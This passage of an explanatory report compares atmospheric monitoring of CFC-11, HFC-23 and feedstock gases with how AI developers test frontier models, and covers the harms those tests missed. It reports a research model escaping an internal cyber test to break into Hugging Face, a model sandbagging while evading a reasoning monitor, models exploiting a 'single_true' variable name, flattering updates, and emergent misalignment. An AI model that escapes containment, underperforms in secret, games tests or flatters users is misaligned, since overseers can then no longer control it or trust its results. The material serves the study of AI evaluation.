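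- **Polluted air over Hawaii.** At the Mauna Loa observatory, autumn air from East Asia carries extra HCFC-22 and other industrial gases. After 2012, and not before, CFC-11 rose and fell with them.

The simulations also suggested that unusual winds accounted for part of the apparent increase, perhaps as much as half. Montzka and colleagues considered whether demolished buildings or accidental by-products could explain the rest, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it.

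Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan were close enough to narrow down where the extra CFC-11 was coming from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because many regions have no station near enough.

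Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that emissions from eastern China had dropped back below their earlier level. They also found that emissions there of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had fallen a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, as one would expect if factories had stopped production first.

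The most likely reason is that China and other countries enforced the ban more strictly, although the evidence for this is mainly the timing. According to the science news service idw, Chinese inspectors reported finding only very small amounts of banned substances compared with what the air measurements implied. The problem would have seemed minor from the inspections alone.

The response avoided a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery but came too late to prevent all the damage. Manufacturers probably used most of the new CFC-11 in foam, which releases it over decades. Montzka and colleagues (2021) estimate that illegal production left an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes in foam by the start of 2020. The range is wide because nobody knows how much the factories made.

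### Two other gaps between reports and the air

HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick plastics. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to report and reduce these emissions. Based on known sources and reported cuts, scientists would expect emissions of 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes a year. Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero (2026) of the WMO report in *Expanding the Watch* that air measurements implied about 14,200 tonnes in 2023. Allowing for measurement uncertainty, they put the gap at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. HFC-23 has 14,700 times the warming potential of carbon dioxide, so the gap is equivalent to 140 to 195 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

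Nobody has explained this gap. Factories may be destroying less HFC-23 than they report. Some of the gas may also form in the air from newer refrigerants, and AGAGE's model would count that portion as ground-level emissions. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members encouraged countries to share measurement-based estimates voluntarily and asked their scientific panel for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

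The remaining gap concerns emissions that the Montreal Protocol allows. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. In 1994 its technical advisers estimated that well-run plants let only about 0.5 percent of their production escape, and expected feedstock use to decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that both the estimate and the forecast were wrong. Reported feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Some of the growth comes from replacing other harmful gases with HFOs, the newest refrigerants, which manufacturers make using carbon tetrachloride.

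Carbon tetrachloride was also an early sign of the problem. After 2010, measurements showed that tens of thousands of tonnes were still escaping each year, far more than a 0.5 percent leak and the other known sources could account for. The current estimate for most feedstocks is 3.6 percent: 2.5 percent during production, 0.5 percent in distribution and 0.6 percent when factories turn the feedstock into the final product. This figure, which comes from data on industrial processes, agrees with the 2 to 4 percent that scientists get by dividing measured emissions by reported production.

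If leakage continues at this rate, the chlorine and bromine that destroy ozone at middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066, a delay of seven years (range 6 to 11). Ozone itself should recover earlier at these latitudes, partly because greenhouse gases cool the stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy ozone. Reimann and colleagues assume that growth in several important feedstocks will stop after 2034. If every feedstock kept growing or shrinking at its recent rate until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years. The problem looks fixable, because plants that met the old 0.5 percent estimate would avoid nearly all of the delay. Even ending feedstock emissions altogether would bring the date forward only to 2065.

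### Substances that were not on the list

In each of these cases, scientists were already tracking a gas they knew was harmful, and they found an unexpected amount of it. To find an unlisted substance, scientists need a sample that contains it and a reason to look.

Staff at Cape Grim have been filling steel tanks with clean air since 1978 so that chemists could later analyse it with instruments that did not yet exist. Johannes Laube and colleagues used this archive, along with old air trapped in deep snow in Greenland, to identify four ozone-depleting gases that nobody had detected in the atmosphere. They reported in 2014 that the gases had first appeared in the 1960s, so industry was almost certainly the source. They put total emissions by 2012 at more than 74,000 tonnes. This was small compared with the million tonnes of CFCs that industry released each year when emissions peaked, but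 two of the four gases were still increasing.

One of the four, CFC-113a, shows how a gas can go unnoticed in a record that already includes it. It has the same atoms as CFC-113, a common solvent, in a different arrangement. AGAGE's instruments do not separate the two gases, so AGAGE reports a single figure for both. CFC-113a could therefore increase while that figure fell.

AGAGE scientists have since detected other new gases themselves. One is HCFC-132b, which forms partway through the manufacture of other chemicals and should not leave the factory. Western and colleagues write that little is known about where its emissions come from.

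Archives work best when people plan them for later analysis. To build a northern counterpart to the Cape Grim record, scientists gathered old tanks of northern air, many of which laboratories had filled for other reasons. These tanks needed stricter checks than the Cape Grim samples, and some of the results for several gases were plainly wrong.

Specimen banks store animal and human tissue, which researchers can later test for chemicals that nobody was looking for when it was collected. The Swedish Museum of Natural History has eggs of Baltic guillemots, a seabird, going back to 1968. The collectors who stored the first eggs had no reason to think of the industrial chemical PFOS, but in 2005 Katrin Holmström and colleagues reported that its concentration in the eggs had risen from 25 nanograms per gram in 1968 to 614 in 2003.

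Stored breast milk showed a similar rise in people. Daiva Meironyté, Koidu Norén and Åke Bergman analysed milk that mothers in Stockholm had given between 1972 and 1997. In 1999 they reported that flame retardants called polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) had increased 57-fold, from 0.07 to 4.02 nanograms per gram of fat. The levels were still low, and the measurements did not show that anyone was ill. But the trend was a good reason for concern, and the European Union banned two of the main commercial mixtures from 2004. Most studies linking PBDEs to lower IQ in children came later.

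Chemists use non-target screening to look for unlisted substances in fresh samples. As in the salmon study, they set a mass spectrometer to record every signal it can, then try to identify only the signals that are new, growing or unusually strong. A station on the Rhine near Basel screens the river this way every day. In 2014 it detected ten large spills of compounds that no one had been monitoring, totalling more than 25 tonnes, according to a 2017 review by Juliane Hollender and colleagues. Laboratories can also keep the data files and search them again when someone suspects a new compound, even if no water is left.

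### Why a record is not enough

Non-target screening misses some pollutants because no single instrument covers them all. The usual method for river water works for substances that dissolve in water and take on an electric charge in the instrument, so it would miss CFC-12. It also works poorly for TFA, because the standard equipment barely separates TFA from other compounds. None of the instruments described here would detect a harm that involves no new substance.

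Someone also has to investigate the odd results, most of which are harmless or have an ordinary explanation. CFC-11 was already declining more slowly than forecast between 2002 and 2012. Scientists knew about the mismatch, but it did not prove that anyone was breaking the treaty, and Montzka and colleagues (2021) attribute part of the pattern to a change in stratospheric winds. Emissions began to rise clearly in 2013, and the report that exposed them appeared five years later.

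Monitoring also finds a substance only after people have released it, which matters most for persistent ones such as CFC-11 and PFOS.

Even a perfect record of how much of a substance is in the environment does not show whether it does harm. Lovelock found CFC-11 all the way to Antarctica and thought it harmless. The observers at Halley Bay measured ozone, which CFCs were damaging. A record like theirs can reveal damage even when nobody has measured the process causing it, but someone then has to find the cause. Farman's group could connect the loss of ozone with CFCs because other people had been measuring CFCs.

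### The state of monitoring in 2026

In September the WMO warned that the ground network that measures the ozone layer is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Dulguerov and colleagues report that the network has more than 50 Dobson instruments, the type used at Halley Bay, and 85 of a newer type called the Brewer, in 55 countries. Many of the instruments are ageing. Dobsons need calibration every five years and Brewers every two, because scientists need an accuracy of 1 to 3 percent to track the ozone layer's slow recovery. Japan has closed the centre that supported calibration for Asia and the south-west Pacific. Satellites cannot replace the ground stations, because scientists need the stations to check satellite measurements.

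The networks that measure CFCs and similar gases have a different problem. They have too few stations near possible sources. Governments have worked on this since 2021. They first asked for a study of the gaps and the costs, then for a map of possible sites, and in 2024 they allowed a trust fund to pay for this kind of monitoring. In 2025 they moved ahead with plans for pilot projects.

At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, delegates discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, and who would pay for them, who could use the data and who would be liable. They could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision. If a factory in an unmonitored region began making CFC-11 tomorrow, the remote stations would probably still detect the global increase after a few years, but scientists might not be able to tell which country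 it came from.

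## Which hazards do AI developers test for before release?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, test them before release mainly for a few severe dangers. These are usually help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, the ability to speed up AI research, and escape from human control. Each of these hazard categories has its own tests. Twelve companies have published frameworks for managing such dangers, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and California now requires the largest developers to publish one.

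Developers also test for more ordinary harms. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, check how their models respond to users who mention suicide or eating disorders, and mostly compare the scores with those of earlier models. For severe harms, companies usually set a threshold in advance, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards.

### How does a named danger become a test?

A hazard-category test has four steps:

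1. The company names a threat and describes how a model could contribute to it.
2. It sets a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do for the danger to become serious.
3. It builds tasks that stand in for that ability and picks a score that counts as a warning.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. The company must sufficiently reduce the risk from a High model before releasing it, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a High model can give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, while a Critical model can help an expert create a dangerous new one or can carry out the whole process without a person.

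### The biological tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four tests in which the model mostly had to work out what went wrong in an experiment. OpenAI used these tests because it assumes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the kind that scientists learn at the bench and rarely write down.

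| Test | Questions | Warning score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten lab knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For the test of unwritten knowledge, the warning score is what a panel of experts gets when the most common answer to each question is taken as the panel's. For the other tests, it is roughly the score of an expert who outscores 80 percent of the group.

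Astra refused many questions because OpenAI trains its models not to help with some dangerous biology. A refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct. In the test of unwritten knowledge, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63.3 percent. Counting refusals as correct raises the score to 54 of 60, or 90 percent, so Astra refused about 16 questions. Leaving those out gives 38 of 44, or 86 percent. That is still above 80 percent, so the result does not depend on assuming that Astra could have answered every question it refused.

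Astra exceeded three of the four warning scores, and OpenAI treated it as High. In four harder tests, for the Critical threshold, the model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect what it does. Astra scored below the warning level on all four. In one, it predicted how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell would package DNA, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the real one, below the warning score of 0.600. OpenAI acknowledges that these warning scores are hard to set, and for the three newest tests it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

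OpenAI retired two older tests partly because it doubted that their tasks reflected the danger. In one, the model had to find which of five proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one does. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a variable name that contained the phrase "single_true". In the other, computer models of DNA binding graded the designs, so the AI model could raise its score by copying their mistakes. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the High tests, because recent models do so well on them that a higher score may mean little.

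Anthropic tests for the same danger somewhat differently. Its first threshold, CB-1, covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. The second, CB-2, covers models that can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58 percent on the same virology questions that OpenAI uses. Anthropic compares its model's score with the average expert's 22.1 percent, while OpenAI uses a better expert's 31 percent, but both companies' models score far above both figures.

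For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on people's judgement. Experts planned hypothetical attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert gave a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, urged the company to work with third parties on new CB-2 tests and independent risk assessments. The request is reasonable because Anthropic sells the model and also chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and judges the results.

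### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in any category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100 percent on a test built from 41 known flaws, but it might have learned about some of them in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that became public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

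In response to the test results, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It also limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

### Which hazards are on which list?

Two legal lists of hazards now exist alongside the companies' own. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The table compares both with the companies' lists. The column for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes the September 2025 version of its framework.

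| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If no human meaningfully oversees them |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As part of loss of control | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Partly exploratory | Exploratory | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Exploratory | Yes | Yes | No |

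A hazard can be on a list even if there is no good test for it. Both legal lists include nuclear weapons, for instance, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that nobody can fully study that risk without access to classified information.

Manipulation has moved on and off the lists more than any other hazard. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion and said it would address it through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The EU Code listed harmful manipulation three months later, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for it that September. In May 2026 OpenAI listed manipulation again, but only in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to explain how it meets the new laws. The company still bases its own decisions on the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2026).

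OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before it. The argument has some merit, because the success of an influence campaign depends on real audiences, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. For example, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough on a simulated influence campaign to suggest that it had reached a manipulation threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. However, monitoring finds harm only after it has begun. In 1922, a US health official similarly expected ordinary use of leaded gasoline to reveal any risk, but nobody went on to monitor the public, whereas OpenAI does at least investigate how people use its models.

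Anthropic has changed its rules for managing hazards more than the list of hazards it tests for. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in 2023, required safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them in time. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calls for regular reports on the risks of all its models and outside review.

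OpenAI most recently changed when it tests its models. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped from an internal cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test before public release comes too late to prevent such an incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, the company tests whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions.

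### Why test from a list?

OpenAI has published five criteria for choosing some hazards over others, which Longterm Wiki quotes: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Net new" roughly means that the model makes possible something that people could not already do. The last criterion covers harms that leave no time to react or that nobody can undo. If a company can study only a few dangers thoroughly, it makes sense to begin with those where waiting to learn from the first accident would do the most harm.

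A test also needs a named threat. Without one, developers have no obvious task to set, no group of experts to compare the model with and no score that should stop a release. OpenAI could compare Astra with virologists because it had decided that laboratory skill was what mattered. A named threshold also makes it easier to hold a company to its word. Outsiders can ask why a company released a model that scored 56 percent when the warning score was 31 percent, but they would struggle to show that it had failed to look for "anything dangerous".

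Good tests take a lot of work. For the virology questions alone, 36 experts took the exam to provide a comparison, and other tests use unpublished data from outside laboratories. Safeguards also take resources from other uses. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the company's use of computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

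These are good reasons to have a list, and if developers abandoned hazard-category tests, people would be less protected against known dangers. But a model that stays below every threshold may still be unsafe.

### What can a list miss?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, made this objection in 2024. They said that a safety claim based on such tests assumes that the evaluators have thought of every important threat, that the tasks measure the dangerous ability, and that the evaluators have got the model to show what it can do. They argued that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, and that regulators should require developers to state and defend each one. A better virology exam can strengthen the case that a model's biological abilities are limited, but it provides no evidence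 about threats that nobody has identified.

The criteria for choosing hazards can also exclude harms that people have thought of. In 1925 critics considered it plausible that lead from exhaust would injure the public, but nobody could have measured a small loss of intelligence across a whole population, and lead poisoning was not new. A committee that applied OpenAI's five criteria might well have left lead off the list, although the damage was irreversible. Ozone loss would have failed the criteria in 1930 because nobody had a reason to think it plausible.

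SB 53 has a similar gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Leaded gasoline may have contributed to a loss of hundreds of millions of IQ points, and CFCs thinned the ozone layer over a continent, but no single incident caused either. An AI model that did each of its users a little harm every day would also fall outside the definition, however large the total. The single-incident limit makes the law easier to apply, since courts can identify an incident and count its victims, but it excludes gradual, widespread harm, which took longest to prove in the case of lead.

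Developers can misjudge even the hazards they test for. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The report adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

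An AI model might deliberately do badly on a safety test, a problem that chemical testers never had. When OpenAI told the model Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect a model that secretly underperformed. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would underperform without being told to.

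### Do developers have to look beyond the list?

The EU Code requires companies that sign it to assess four listed risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also use a structured process to identify other serious risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include harm to mental health, privacy, the environment and economic security, and it calls for some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. SB 53 has no comparable duty, because it limits catastrophic risk to a few named kinds of conduct.

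OpenAI had a process for identifying unknown risks before the Code, in its 2023 framework, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* now describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on the company's own research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry groups and governments. Anthropic uses an automated audit to look for surprising actions that its models take on their own initiative, and its system card discusses what the audit might miss.

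OpenAI's assessment currently identifies four risk categories, the same four that the EU Code already lists. The company may have considered other risks and rejected them for good reasons, but it names none in its account of the process. A regulator therefore could not tell from that account whether OpenAI searched thoroughly or adopted the EU's list.

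## Has AI done harm through channels its tests did not cover?

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, the developer means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built. Several AI systems have passed their tests and then behaved in ways, or had effects, that the tests did not cover. The table lists five cases. The best documented is a ChatGPT update that flattered its users. Evidence of harm is weaker for the others, and one has appeared only in experiments.

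| Problem | What the tests covered | Who noticed | What followed | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Abilities, misuse, users' approval | Users, within days | Flattery tests before release | Foreseen but unmeasured |
| Dependence and mental-health crises | Replies about suicide and self-harm | Users' families, among others | Tests for dependence, delusions and mania | Foreseen but unmeasured |
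| Malicious answers after training on insecure code | Mainly the task being trained | Researchers, by accident | A set of unrelated questions | Unforeseen |
| Doctors' loss of skill | Results with the AI switched on | Researchers comparing records | A trial that found no loss | Foreseen but unmeasured |
| Unintended actions on websites | Performance on web tasks | The developer, months later | No live web access in internal tests | Foreseen but noticed late |

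### The update that flattered users

In the last stage of training, GPT-4o wrote answers, several reward signals scored them, and training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of earlier chats.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the model. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although some covered questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and they seemed to like it. Experienced staff chatted with the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off.

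None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but it scored well, so OpenAI released it to users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

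The new version of ChatGPT complimented users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. ChatGPT replied with aphorisms praising hunger.

OpenAI's first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account adds that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

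The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their approval produces more flattery, and the flattering model then scores better on a test of their approval. Similarly, CFC-12 looked safe in the guinea pig tests because it was stable, and that stability later let it reach the ozone layer.

OpenAI already had reason to build the missing test. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

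The testers' unease is harder to judge. Their objection was vague, some were thinking mainly of tone and style, and a company that stopped every release over a hunch would release very little. But OpenAI asks experts to chat with its models because automated tests miss things, and it now calls the decision to launch a mistake. It has since added sycophancy tests and said it will block a release over bad behaviour even if the only evidence is qualitative.

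OpenAI caught the problem within days because the change was large and many people saw it at once. A model only slightly more flattering than the previous one would have passed the same tests, and its users might never have complained.

### Dependence and mental-health crises

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused primarily on this use. Users had adopted a use that testers had not concentrated on, much as manufacturers had when they moved CFCs from sealed refrigerators into spray cans.

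When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI had standard tests for replies about suicide and self-harm, but none for emotional dependence or signs of delusions and mania. It added tests for both that autumn and ran them on the August model and an October update. The table, from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), shows the share of replies that an automated grader did not judge unsafe.

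| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August model's lowest score on the 11 older tests was 65.3 percent, so its two worst results were in the areas that OpenAI had not been testing. This is partly because OpenAI builds such tests from conversations that its current models handle badly. A new test therefore starts with low scores, which do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. Still, the rapid improvement suggests that the main obstacle had been that OpenAI had no measurement to improve.

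Clinicians also saw progress. They found that the October model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies to difficult messages than GPT-4o did, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even experts don't always know what a good reply is.

OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer calculated that with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, although some belong to more than one group.

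Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 70 of every 100,000 users have signs of mania or psychosis, and that a program detects 60 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about 160 people, more than twice the true number, and about 100 of them would be false alarms. A stricter program would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people who need help. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

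The new tests may also have been too short. OpenAI had acknowledged that its systems sometimes did not behave as intended in sensitive situations, and it named long conversations as an area to improve. A test of single replies can miss a danger that builds up over weeks, just as a two-hour exposure test can miss a slow poison. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new tests that simulate extended conversations. The company later described recognising risk that "only becomes clear over time" as a difficult, long-term problem.

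### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families have sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. The families say their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The bankruptcy is little evidence of whether the families are right, because the company was also struggling to earn money, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with the family of a teenager who died, but a settlement doesn't establish the cause of a death.

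OpenAI faces similar claims about ChatGPT, and by February 2026 a court had coordinated some of them into one proceeding in California. The company asks people to reserve judgement because, it says, the first court filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

OpenAI also points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any very popular product will have some users in crisis. That is true, and it means nobody can tell from the weekly figures how many people ChatGPT made worse, but it doesn't mean the number is small. Similarly, Robert Kehoe was right that people take in some lead from natural sources, but he still needed to find out how much gasoline added.

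To measure a chatbot's effect, investigators would have to follow similar people who used it to different degrees, or who used versions that respond differently. They would also have to allow for the possibility that people turn to chatbots because they are already lonely or unwell. Similarly, Herbert Needleman could not rule out that slower children swallowed more lead. Even a good study would give only an average effect. It could not settle what happened to a particular teenager, which courts have to decide from the details of each case.

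A chatbot may do harm by responding badly to someone already in crisis, or by helping to cause the crisis. OpenAI's tests give direct evidence about the quality of replies, but much less about whether months of use make a healthy person dependent or deluded.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they had found by accident. While studying whether language models can describe habits learned in training, they noticed that a model trained to write insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned with human values. They then asked it about other subjects.

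Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, and less often on a wider set. The original GPT-4o never did so on the eight questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

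The effect depended on both the code's flaws and its apparent purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training set contained secure code, or insecure code presented as teaching material. Something in the model's training had linked writing bad code for an unsuspecting user with being malicious in general.

Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that training on other subjects could also cause it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Rewarding a reasoning model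 for bad answers also produced the effect, although a reward gives the model much less information than a full set of examples does.

They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they interpreted as a "toxic persona", became stronger in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it artificially made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The model seems to learn from the bad examples what kind of character would give such answers, and then to answer other questions as that character would. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four other models and linked them to web texts about villains and domination.

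This effect is not known to have harmed anyone outside a laboratory, and it may be rarer with ordinary training data. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, though it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The effect is also easy to reverse. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, 200 harmless examples suppressed it fully.

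Of the five cases, this one is most like the damage to the ozone layer. Researchers knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals, but that would not have led them to expect that training a model on flawed Python would make it talk of enslaving people. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on programming would have found insecure code and nothing else. OpenAI's researchers now test for the effect with 44 of Betley's questions, most of which are unrelated to the training data.

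### What happens when doctors lose the AI?

AI can also affect people's skills, even if every answer it gives is correct. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Randomised trials suggested that doctors find more adenomas with this help, but those trials measured how well doctors do while the AI is on.

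*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI after the centres had introduced it. The investigators compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 that the doctors performed without AI in the three months afterwards. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

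The study was not randomised, so the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. The doctors may also have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the others even if the doctors had lost no skill. The decline remained after the investigators adjusted for some differences between patients.

A Norwegian trial did not find a loss of skill after doctors used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent.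 After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rates without AI were about the same before and after the period with it.

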